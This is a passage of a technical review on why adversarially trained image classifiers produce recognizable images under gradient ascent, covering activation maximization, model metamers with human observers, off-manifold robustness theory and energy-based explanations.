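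Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP typically scores a photograph with a matching caption slightly above random static. A search that favors coarse patterns can therefore find recognizable images in CLIP, even though noisy images with higher scores exist. In Gemma's middle layers, however, even random static scores higher than photographs, so changing how the search moves through the same space may not be enough to find a recognizable image.

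## What do adversarially trained networks show when visualized without constraints?

The methods in the previous section change the search or its objective. Researchers can instead keep plain gradient ascent on pixels and train the network differently. After adversarial training, a network often has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that its input gradient looks meaningful to people and that following it adds features they recognize. Most of the evidence is example pictures that researchers judged by eye, but one group tested recognition with human participants.

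### Gradients and large perturbations

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". For each test image, they displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale the rest. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the image, while the standard networks' gradients had no coherent pattern.

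They then took many gradient steps that raised the loss on the correct label, and let the image move much farther than the changes used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, one robust network was trained to resist changes with an L2 norm of up to 1, and the search allowed changes of up to 40. On CIFAR10, the corresponding limits were 0.314 and 4.7. With the standard networks, each photograph became a noisy version of itself, while with the robust networks it often came to look like another class. For MNIST with a per-pixel limit, the training and search limits were both 0.3, so that example does not show what happens beyond the training range.

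This search starts from a photograph and moves away from the correct class, so it is not quite activation maximization. Tsipras and colleagues described the experiments as exploratory and did not measure how recognizable the images were. They also credited an earlier result by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalized large input gradients during training and found that adversarial examples of digits and letters resembled the target class.

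The change is easiest to see in a linear classifier, because its weights are its gradient. Tsipras and colleagues trained two linear classifiers, one standard and one adversarially trained for robustness, to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The damage an attacker can do to such a classifier is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights, so adversarial training in effect penalizes that sum. The sum was 41.08 in the standard classifier and 13.69 in the robust one. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas the robust one used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold. On the training images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 13.69% to 76.05% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05%.

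### Maximizing single units

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied activation maximization. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet, using adversarial changes with an L2 norm of up to 3. A change with a norm of 3, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 color values, alters each value by about 0.008, or two brightness steps.

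They maximized single units in the penultimate layer, whose activations the network combines linearly into class scores. The search took 200 gradient steps and used no blurring, random shifts or penalties. It limited how far the image could move to 1,000, but this had no effect because two images with color values between 0 and 1 can be at most √150,528 ≈ 388 apart.

With a standard ResNet-50, the search easily found images that strongly activated the unit, but they looked meaningless. They often still resembled the starting image, and those that had changed more contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. With the robust network, the same procedure produced features that Engstrom and colleagues could easily recognize, such as stripes or red limbs.

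A given unit of the robust network produced the same concept from different starting images, including random noise. The noise starts matter because a search that begins from a photograph may keep some of the photograph's content. The concepts also appeared in the test photographs that activated the units most. Results for the full ImageNet were nearly identical. The appendix includes randomly chosen units as well as selected ones, so the pictures are not only the best cases.

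Engstrom and colleagues also compared these images with regularized ones from standard networks. Adding random shifts and rotations improved the images from VGG16, which they considered the best modern standard network for this purpose, but the results remained much harder to recognize than the unregularized images from the robust network.

The researchers made all of these comparisons by eye. Nobody outside their group named the concepts, and the paper has no score for how consistent they were. The experiment also covers only the last layer before the class scores, where units might be easier to recognize because they are close to the classes.

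The researchers did measure accuracy, both on ordinary images and under a 20-step attack with an L2 norm of up to 3:

| Network | Restricted ImageNet, no attack | Restricted ImageNet, attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The robust ImageNet network produced recognizable images even though it misclassified almost two-thirds of the attacked photographs. It was also a considerably worse classifier than the standard network.

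### Matching a whole representation

In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues started from one image, x₁, and tried to reproduce the penultimate-layer activations of another, x₂. Writing R(x) for the list of these activations and δ for the change to x₁, they minimized

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

over 10,000 steps. With the standard network, the results mostly resembled the starting image, as they had in Ilyas and colleagues' version of this search. The robust network instead produced images that resembled the target in their main features, though not in every detail, whether the search began from another photograph or from noise.

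The robust network could also reconstruct photographs from ImageNet classes not in its training data, and even structured random patterns, so its reconstructions were not just typical examples of its nine classes.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared the networks without relying on visual judgment, by limiting the length of δ and measuring how closely the activations could match the target's. The standard network's activations came close to the target's with very little change to the image. The robust network's came close only when the limit was far larger than the 3 used in training. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's behavior well outside the small region around each photograph that it directly controls. This measurement shows only that the image has to change a lot to match the target in the robust network. A large change could still be noise, so the claim that the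 change is meaningful depends on the pictures.

### Generating images with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, asked whether ascent on class scores could replace an image generator. They calculated the mean and covariance of each class's training images and drew a random starting image from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. For ImageNet, they did both at a quarter of the full width and height, then enlarged the starting image by copying pixels. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for the chosen class, moving the image a distance of up to 40.

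Such a starting image already has the typical colors of its class and some of its coarse layout, with less fine detail than noise. The robust classifier adds the recognizable features but doesn't have to create the whole image, so the result is weaker evidence about unconstrained ascent than the images Engstrom and colleagues generated from noise.

Santurkar and colleagues showed a random selection of images and also scored them using the Inception Score. The score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images cover many classes.

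| Images | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN, an image generator | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP, an older generator | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a much worse Fréchet Inception Distance, 36.0 against 7.4. This distance compares the statistics of a network's activations for generated and real images, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so tend to make the classifier used for scoring confident. Part of the high Inception Score may therefore come from patterns that people do not see. The comparison is also inexact because BigGAN's images were slightly larger.

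The classifier that generated the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network does not need to classify well to produce recognizable features for many classes. Robust training makes the cues a network uses easier to see, but those cues may not be part of the labeled object. When Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier on only horses and zebras, limiting how much the perturbations could change each color value, it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. Following its gradient from a zebra did not produce a plausible horse.

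### How much robustness does the effect require?

All of these networks had learned from adversarial examples, so the effect could have been a peculiarity of that training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a defense that needs no adversarial examples. It averages a network's output f over many noisy copies of the image:

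f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Here, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of σ in each color value. Averaging guarantees a certain amount of robustness. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities after averaging, no change shorter than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this distance is about 0.53.

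Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added random noise. At each of 300 steps, they averaged the gradient of a class score over 20 noisy copies of the image, and they kept the image within a distance of 40 from the original photograph. The results took on coherent features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. A standard network produced a grainy version of the original.

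More smoothing produced more coherent images. At σ = 1, the images tended to show a single example of the class, while at σ = 0.25 they contained separate, scattered features. The global layout was still often wrong. For example, one image for the class "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes. A network also trained adversarially was more robust, but its images did not look much better.

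The experiment changes both the training, which uses noisy images, and the search, which averages over noisy copies. Kaur and colleagues found that using one noisy copy per step gave slightly less developed images than using 20, and that using more than 20 made little difference. This suggests that heavy averaging within each step is not essential. However, fresh noise would also average out over 300 steps, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the training from that of the search.

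Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, looked at networks that are only slightly robust. They trained CIFAR10 networks against changes of at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps per color value, and measured their accuracy under a 10-step attack:

| Largest change in training | No attack | Attack of 4 steps per value | Attack of 8 steps per value |
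|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the content of the photograph. When Aggarwal and colleagues changed images by up to 32 brightness steps to raise these networks' loss, the changes often turned one class into another, such as a cat into a dog or a frog into a deer. With the standard network, the changes added only noise. Even the smallest training limit was enough to produce this difference, and it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

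This seems to conflict with the results of Salvatore and colleagues, who got only noise from a CIFAR10 network with 43.21% robust accuracy, but their search started from static and stopped at 90% confidence. Aggarwal and colleagues started from photographs, which already contain an animal's outline, fur and background, so turning a cat into a dog requires adding far less structure than generating a dog from static. The gradients of a slightly robust network may therefore be good enough to alter a photograph but not to produce a recognizable image from static.

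Aggarwal and colleagues also judged these images by eye, but they measured how well networks could locate birds in photographs too. A program drew a box around the region that contributed most to the class score and counted it as correct if it overlapped enough with the true box. With a standard ResNet-50, 60.37% of the boxes were correct. The least robust of the adversarially trained networks, which had the smallest training limit, did best at 77.93%, and the figure fell to 69.93% for the largest limit. This is evidence that slight robustness makes a network attend more to the whole object, but it doesn't show whether an optimized image would be recognizable.

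### Tests with human observers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful measurements. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a particular photograph. To make one, Feather and colleagues started from random noise and used gradient descent to bring its activations at a chosen layer closer to the photograph's. They accepted the resulting image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and the network gave the image and the photograph the same class.

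People then saw each image briefly and assigned it to one of 16 categories. For ten standard networks of various designs, people's accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers, although the networks still classified the images correctly. Many of the metamers from late layers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

Activation maximization pushes one unit's activation as high as possible, often far beyond its normal range, whereas a metamer is optimized to match the activations that a real photograph produces across a whole layer. Since metamers can also be unrecognizable, unnaturally high activations cannot be the only reason that optimized images are unrecognizable.

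Second, noise in a metamer can be left over from the random starting image, because nothing removes a pattern of pixels that the network doesn't respond to. In activation maximization, the gradient adds a pattern only if the network responds to it. A change in training may therefore not affect metamers and optimized images equally.

In this test too, people recognized metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those from the matching standard networks. Recognition was still well short of perfect for the late layers, and choosing from only 16 categories lets people guess correctly even from badly distorted images. Adversarial training also made metamers more recognizable in most tests of networks that recognize spoken words.

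Feather and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. They trained networks on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones, and this did not make the metamers more recognizable. They also penalized differences between neighboring pixels while making metamers from a standard AlexNet, which improved recognition less than adversarial training did, so adversarial training does more than smooth the image.

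The random changes that failed were much smaller than the random noise that Kaur and colleagues used successfully, which may explain the different results. A random change with an L2 norm of 3 alters a typical color value by about 0.008, while noise with σ = 0.5 alters it by 0.5, about 65 times as much.

Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated with how well people recognized metamers from the final layer (ρ = 0.73). Most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks of varying robustness, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers recognizable.

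They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its internal maps before shrinking them, to reduce aliasing. The other began with fixed filters modeled on the visual cortex of primates and had noise added to their responses during training. People recognized metamers from the smoothed network much more often than those from the other, mainly at intermediate layers. This is the closest available test of whether smoother downsampling makes images from a trained network more readable, and it suggests that architecture is part of the reason such images are hard to read. The smoothed network was also more robust than an ordinary AlexNet, so its improvement over that network may not come from the downsampling alone.

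Other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more often than metamers from standard networks. The metamers that people recognized were generally the ones that other networks recognized too. Much of what makes a standard network's metamers unrecognizable is therefore specific to that network.

Robustness and readable gradients are still connected in some way. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) reversed the usual experiment. They trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients, and the classifiers became significantly more robust.

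### CLIP and current uses

More recent work has extended the comparison to CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a search that starts from a nearly uniform gray image and adjusts it to match a caption. If φ(x) is CLIP's representation of the image and ψ(t) its representation of the text, the search minimizes

‖φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − ψ(t)/‖ψ(t)‖‖²

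This equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity of the two representations, so minimizing it maximizes the same kind of score that produced noise when Salvatore and colleagues maximized it with ordinary CLIP. A second version of the search matches a photograph instead of a caption. With non-robust image encoders, the search finds images that people cannot interpret, which the paper attributes to the search's similarity to an adversarial attack.

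The search is still somewhat constrained, because the image can move a distance of at most 100 from the gray start. The paper describes this limit as a form of regularization, but it is loose, since the farthest possible 224 × 224 image is only about 194 from uniform gray.

Robust training also appears to make CLIP's text encoder easier to invert and interpret, according to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025). The paper did not test whether its results hold for the largest CLIP image encoders, because training them required more computing power than was available.

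The gradients of robust classifiers are also used to generate images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses them to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen class. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images by inverting a "quasi-robust" classifier. Much like the networks that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, this classifier is trained with a small perturbation limit so that it stays accurate on ordinary photographs.

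In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use a robust classifier to correct errors in a flow model, a generator that gradually transforms noise into an image. They run the model forward from noise and backward from real images, and train the classifier to distinguish the two kinds of intermediate image. The classifier's gradient then nudges new samples toward those that came from real images. Adversarial training is one of two techniques they use to keep this gradient stable and meaningful. The corrections improved image quality, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, on CIFAR10 and a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

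Robust networks can also supply a measure of distance between images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, look for counterfactual images, which show what would have to change in a photograph for a classifier to give a different answer. Their measure is based on the matrix

G(x) = Σ_k w_k J_k(x)ᵀJ_k(x)

where J_k contains the derivatives of layer k of a robust network with respect to the pixels, and w_k adjusts for the size of the layer. The squared length of a small change δ is then δᵀGδ. G has the same role as M⁻¹ in the previous section's account of preconditioning, except that it comes from a trained network instead of the statistics of photographs. A change counts as large if it strongly affects the robust network's activations.

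Zaher and colleagues use this measure to find a smooth path from the original photograph to an image of the target class, then shorten the path while keeping the classifier's new prediction. On three image datasets, the method outperformed earlier methods that measured distance in pixels or with a standard network's features. The search runs through an image generator, StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3, so much of the realism comes from the generator. The classifier under study can be an ordinary one, because the robust network only measures distance.

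## Why do adversarially trained networks have readable gradients?

The leading explanation is that robust training makes a network much less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images, but leaves it sensitive to differences between natural images. The gradient then consists mostly of realistic changes, which people can recognize. Experiments support this explanation, but the researchers who proposed it did not prove that robust training must have this effect.

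### How much freedom ordinary training leaves

Two classifiers can give the same answers and still have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, demonstrated this by adding the same function g of the image to every class score f_i:

f̃_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the class probabilities and the loss unchanged for every image, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it changes the gradient of each score by ∇g(x). If g increases as an image looks more like a particular pattern of static, maximizing any class score will tend to produce that static.

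This trick leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, but adding a small ripple to the loss can change that gradient too. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a slope of up to 10 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10.

Bojan and colleagues give this freedom as a reason for guiding their image generator with a robust classifier. They argue that the classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This is true of loss gradients, but adding g to every score leaves the loss gradient, and therefore the attack, unchanged. Even a robust network could in principle have arbitrary score gradients.

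Training also leaves the gradient partly free in directions that point off the image manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020. For a smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, there are functions that are zero everywhere on the manifold but have almost any chosen gradient at right angles to it. Adding one of these functions to a network's output would change its gradient without changing its answer for any image on the manifold. The paper also stresses that in real networks, the network's capacity, the optimizer and any regularization constrain this part of the gradient.

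### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed that robust training supplies the missing constraint. Their account uses the tangent space at an image x, which contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay on the manifold. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a change inside the tangent space, and P_⊥ the operation that keeps only the part at right angles to it. Let u be random noise with variance σ² in each color value. An output f of the network has off-manifold robustness ρ₁ if

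E[(f(x + P_⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

The numerator measures the response to the off-manifold part of the noise, and the denominator measures the response to all of it. The gradient has on-manifold alignment ρ₂ if

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

This is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. For both measures, smaller values mean that the network responds mainly to changes along the manifold.

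Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios are equal when the noise is very small. A Taylor expansion gives f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·u. The average square of this change is σ²‖∇f(x)‖², because the noise is independent in each color value. For off-manifold noise, the change is ∇f(x)·P_⊥u, and its average square is σ²‖P_⊥∇f(x)‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the share of the gradient outside the tangent space.

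The theorem lets researchers study the gradient by adding noise and measuring the response, but it does not explain why a network would be robust off the manifold. For larger noise, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves. The theorem applies to images on the manifold, whereas activation maximization often starts from static, which is far from it.

### What would the best possible classifier do?

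Srinivas and colleagues argue that a Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for a given distribution of images, has on-manifold gradients. If all classes are equally common, it calculates the probability of class i as

p(i|x) = p(x|i) / Σ_j p(x|j)

where p(x|i) is the probability density of image x among images of class i. Off the manifold, every density is zero and the formula is undefined. The researchers therefore use a slightly noisy version of the distribution, which gives every image some probability. The gradient is then

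∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

Each gradient on the right is a direction that makes the image more typical of one class. Srinivas and colleagues treat these directions as tangent to the manifold, so any weighted sum of them is tangent too.

They then separate each image into a signal, the pixels that help to identify the class, and a distractor, the pixels that do not. In photographs of cats and dogs with similar backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. If the background contributes the same gradient d for every class, its total contribution is d − Σ_j p(j|x)d = 0, because the probabilities sum to one. The classifier's gradient therefore lies on what they call the signal manifold, and they hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on this manifold.

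Some tasks have no useful division into signal and distractor. Every part of a handwritten digit can matter, and with many diverse classes even the background may help identify the object. The proof also assumes that the signal and the distractor are independent within each class. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus haze, and another records only the haze. The second pixel alone gives no information about the class, but the best classifier would still use it to subtract the haze from the first.

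*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) points to another complication. If two classes overlap in the directions where images vary most, the optimal classifier also has to use directions where they vary little. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions and differ in two independent features:

| Feature | Class averages | Variance | Weight in the optimal classifier |
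|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse shape | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint texture | −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 200 |

Each weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. The texture accounts for more than 99.99% of the gradient's squared length, so even the best possible classifier's gradient would look like the faint texture. This gradient may lie on the manifold, because real images vary slightly in texture. People therefore can't always read a gradient that lies on the manifold.

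A robust classifier would have to stop using most of the texture and would lose some accuracy as a result. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) similarly attributes readable gradients to robust networks relying mainly on robust features. This agrees with the off-manifold account to the extent that non-robust features lie in directions where photographs hardly vary.

### Why a uniform penalty acts mainly off the manifold

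Adversarial training and similar methods discourage sensitivity in every direction, without any information about where the manifold lies. Srinivas and colleagues explain their uneven effect with a simpler method, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient to the loss. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the penalty splits into two:

loss + λ‖∇f‖² = loss + λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖²

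The network can tell images apart only if its output changes along the manifold, so reducing the on-manifold part of the gradient too far raises the loss. The off-manifold part does not affect the loss on the training images, so training can reduce that part freely.

For the linear unit discussed earlier, this penalty is the same as weight decay. Each training step multiplies w_⊥, the part of the weights perpendicular to all the training images, by 1 − 2ηλ. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.998, and after 5,000 steps w_⊥ has shrunk to less than 0.005% of its original length. The unit then barely responds to changes perpendicular to the training images.

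Real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, but the penalty still has an uneven effect. Suppose the best weight in a direction with variance v would be w* without a penalty. For squared error, training with the penalty minimizes

v(w − w*)² + λw²

which gives w = w*·v/(v + λ). The table shows how much of the original weight remains:

| Penalty λ | Direction with variance 1 | Direction with variance 0.0001 |
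|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.001% |

A moderate penalty nearly eliminates the low-variance direction and barely affects the other. A very strong penalty also removes most of the response that the unit needs.

In deep networks, robustness off the manifold may lower accuracy on ordinary images after all. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) estimates the tangent space at each training image and avoids training on adversarial examples with a large off-manifold part, which improves accuracy on ordinary images. One possible reason is that adversarial training requires the correct answer some distance from the photograph, which may be harder to combine with accurate classification than a gradient penalty that applies only at the photograph itself.

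### Tests with an autoencoder and a diffusion model

To test their account on CIFAR10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Small changes to these numbers show how an image can vary realistically, which gives a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then added random changes of a fixed size to the images, either inside this space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

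They did this for ResNet18 networks trained with different amounts of gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or adversarial training. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the researchers strengthened the robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same. Eventually on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. All three training methods showed this pattern.

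Even if a network is less sensitive to off-manifold changes, most of its gradient can still point off the manifold, because far more dimensions lie off it than on it. CIFAR10 images have 3,072 dimensions, with 128 inside the estimated tangent space and 2,944 outside it, a ratio of 1 to 23. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie in the tangent space, a typical small on-manifold change would have to move the output √23 ≈ 4.8 times as far as an off-manifold change of equal length.

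The researchers also measured how readable the gradients were. As a reference, they used the score, which here means the gradient of the log probability density, ∇log p(x), not a class score. They estimated it with a diffusion model. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image with noise level σ, the score is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

This points from the noisy image toward the model's cleaner version of it. The comparison with the classifier's gradient used LPIPS, which measures how similarly AlexNet responds to two images and matches human judgments of similarity well.

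The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. From these results, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Accuracy on ordinary images | Sensitivity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High off the manifold | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | High | Low off the manifold, largely unchanged on it | Similar to the score |
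| Excessive robustness | Low | Low both on and off the manifold | Less similar to the score |

They found the same rise and fall with adversarial training on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs. The fall is evidence that more robustness does not always mean more readable gradients.

However, the score is an imperfect reference because it covers everything that makes an image probable, including its background, whereas the theory predicts that the classifier's gradient should leave out the distractor. High similarity to the score is therefore stronger evidence that the gradient aligns with natural images in general than that it aligns with the signal.

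Srinivas and colleagues examined the signal directly in a separate experiment. They placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit as a distractor and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

They acknowledge two main gaps. They have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and the diffusion model's score is only a substitute for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. Researchers developing later methods have nevertheless used the account as a working explanation. Zaher and colleagues, for example, cite it to justify using a robust network to measure the distance between images.

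### Alignment as distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, had offered an explanation that does not involve a manifold. Consider a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of x·z. The shortest change that reverses its answer has length

|x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖·|cos δ|

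where δ is the angle between the image x and the gradient z. If two such classifiers see the same image, the one whose boundary is farther away has a gradient that points more nearly along the image or directly opposite to it. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. Later theoretical work, such as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), also links aligned gradients to robustness through the distance to the boundary.

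The result extends to ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Doubling the image x doubles every class score in such a network, so each score f(x) equals x·∇f(x). If h is the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest competitor, a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is h(x)/‖∇h(x)‖. This equals x·∇h(x)/‖∇h(x)‖, the alignment for this pair of classes. Bias terms weaken this connection between distance and alignment.

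Etmann and colleagues tested this with networks trained under gradient penalties of different strengths. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose at first but then leveled off. For individual images, alignment and estimated robustness were closely correlated in an MNIST network but not visibly correlated in any of the ImageNet networks. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the ImageNet networks being less linear.

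The required alignment is also very small. If the color values of a 224 × 224 image have a typical size of 0.5, the image has a length of about 194. For a linear classifier that just withstands a change of length 3, the cosine between the gradient and the image only has to be 3/194 ≈ 0.015. About 0.02% of the gradient's squared length would then lie along the image, and the rest could be noise. The distance to the boundary may contribute, but it does not explain why the whole gradient becomes readable.

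A gradient can also align with the current image without being useful for activation maximization. One that retraces the edges of a dog would score well on alignment even if following it never produced the features of a cat.

### Classifiers as models of image probability

Srinivas and Fleuret explained readable gradients by treating a classifier as an implicit model of which images are probable. They interpret the score of class i as the logarithm of a probability density, apart from a constant:

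p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

Z is again the normalizing constant. Calculating the class probabilities from this density gives the ordinary softmax function. The gradient ∇f_i(x) is then the direction in which the image becomes more probable as an example of class i. Activation maximization of the class score therefore moves the image toward a peak of the density.

Ordinary training does not make this implicit density accurate. Adding g(x) to every score multiplies the density by exp(g(x)), which can make static far more probable than photographs without changing any class probability. In this account, gradients become readable when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

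Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with score matching, a training method that brings ∇f_i closer to the gradient of the real log density. Nobody knows the real density, but the method only needs to minimize

E[trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇log p(x)‖²]

over real images. The first term rewards a density that curves downward around each image, and the second rewards a small gradient there. As a contrast, the researchers trained a network to increase the first term, which they call anti-score-matching, and another with a gradient penalty.

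They then ran gradient ascent on the class scores, starting from random images, and used a separately trained classifier to identify the results. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
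| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Images from the last two networks were also smoother and less noisy, although none looked realistic. The standard network assigned higher density to photographs with added noise than to the originals, which may help explain why ascent on its scores produces noise.

The gradient penalty worked better than score matching even though it does not directly fit the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. The off-manifold account may explain this, since a gradient penalty mainly removes unnecessary responses. The test has the same weakness as the Inception Score, which is that a network scores the images.

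Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, applied the same idea to adversarial training. They describe images in terms of energy, which is low when the implicit density is high:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The usual classification loss is E(x, y) − E(x). An attack on a photograph finds a nearby image with higher energy for the correct class y, and the next training step lowers that energy. Repeating this makes the energy low and flat around real photographs. In a standard network, a photograph lies on an energy slope that leads down and away from natural images. Consistent with this description, measurements on CIFAR10 showed that attacks raised E(x, y) throughout training, and the updates lowered it but had no consistent effect on E(x).

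Random noise can have a similar effect but is a less efficient way to find high-energy images, so Zhu and colleagues predicted that training with noise would require larger changes to the images. They trained CIFAR10 classifiers with noise levels of 8, 16 and 24 brightness steps. Generated objects were hard to recognize at the lowest level, but cars, birds and ships were recognizable at the highest. Kaur and colleagues also obtained coherent images from networks trained with strong noise.

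A model with low, flat energy near photographs still doesn't represent density accurately, because density should fall as an image moves away from the manifold. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) treats adversarial examples as low-density images, which an energy-based model should assign high energy. Adversarial training instead lowers their energy for the correct class.

A classifier can produce recognizable images without being very robust. Grathwohl and colleagues trained one, JEM, to model images as well as classify them. Its training generates images by following the energy downward from random starts, then raises the energy of these images and lowers that of real ones. This directly corrects the model in the places where an ascent from static would otherwise end up. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, JEM's images had an Inception Score of 8.66, versus 7.50 for an adversarially trained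 classifier's. But JEM classified only 6.11% of CIFAR10 images correctly under a 20-step attack that could change each color value by up to 8 brightness levels.

Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods by attacking E(x, y) directly and training the classifier to model images. This raised accuracy under the same attack to 30.55% and the Inception Score to 8.80, but accuracy on ordinary images was 85.16%, below JEM's 92.90%.

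### Does training for readable gradients make a network robust?

If readable gradients and robustness are closely connected, training for the first should also produce the second. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) had already studied input gradients as a way to transfer robustness between networks. Ganz and colleagues removed robust networks from the procedure altogether. They trained classifiers only on unaltered images, with the loss

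classification loss + λ Σ_y [1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y))]

where g(x, y) is a target gradient that should make image x look more like class y. The added term controls the gradient's direction but not its length.

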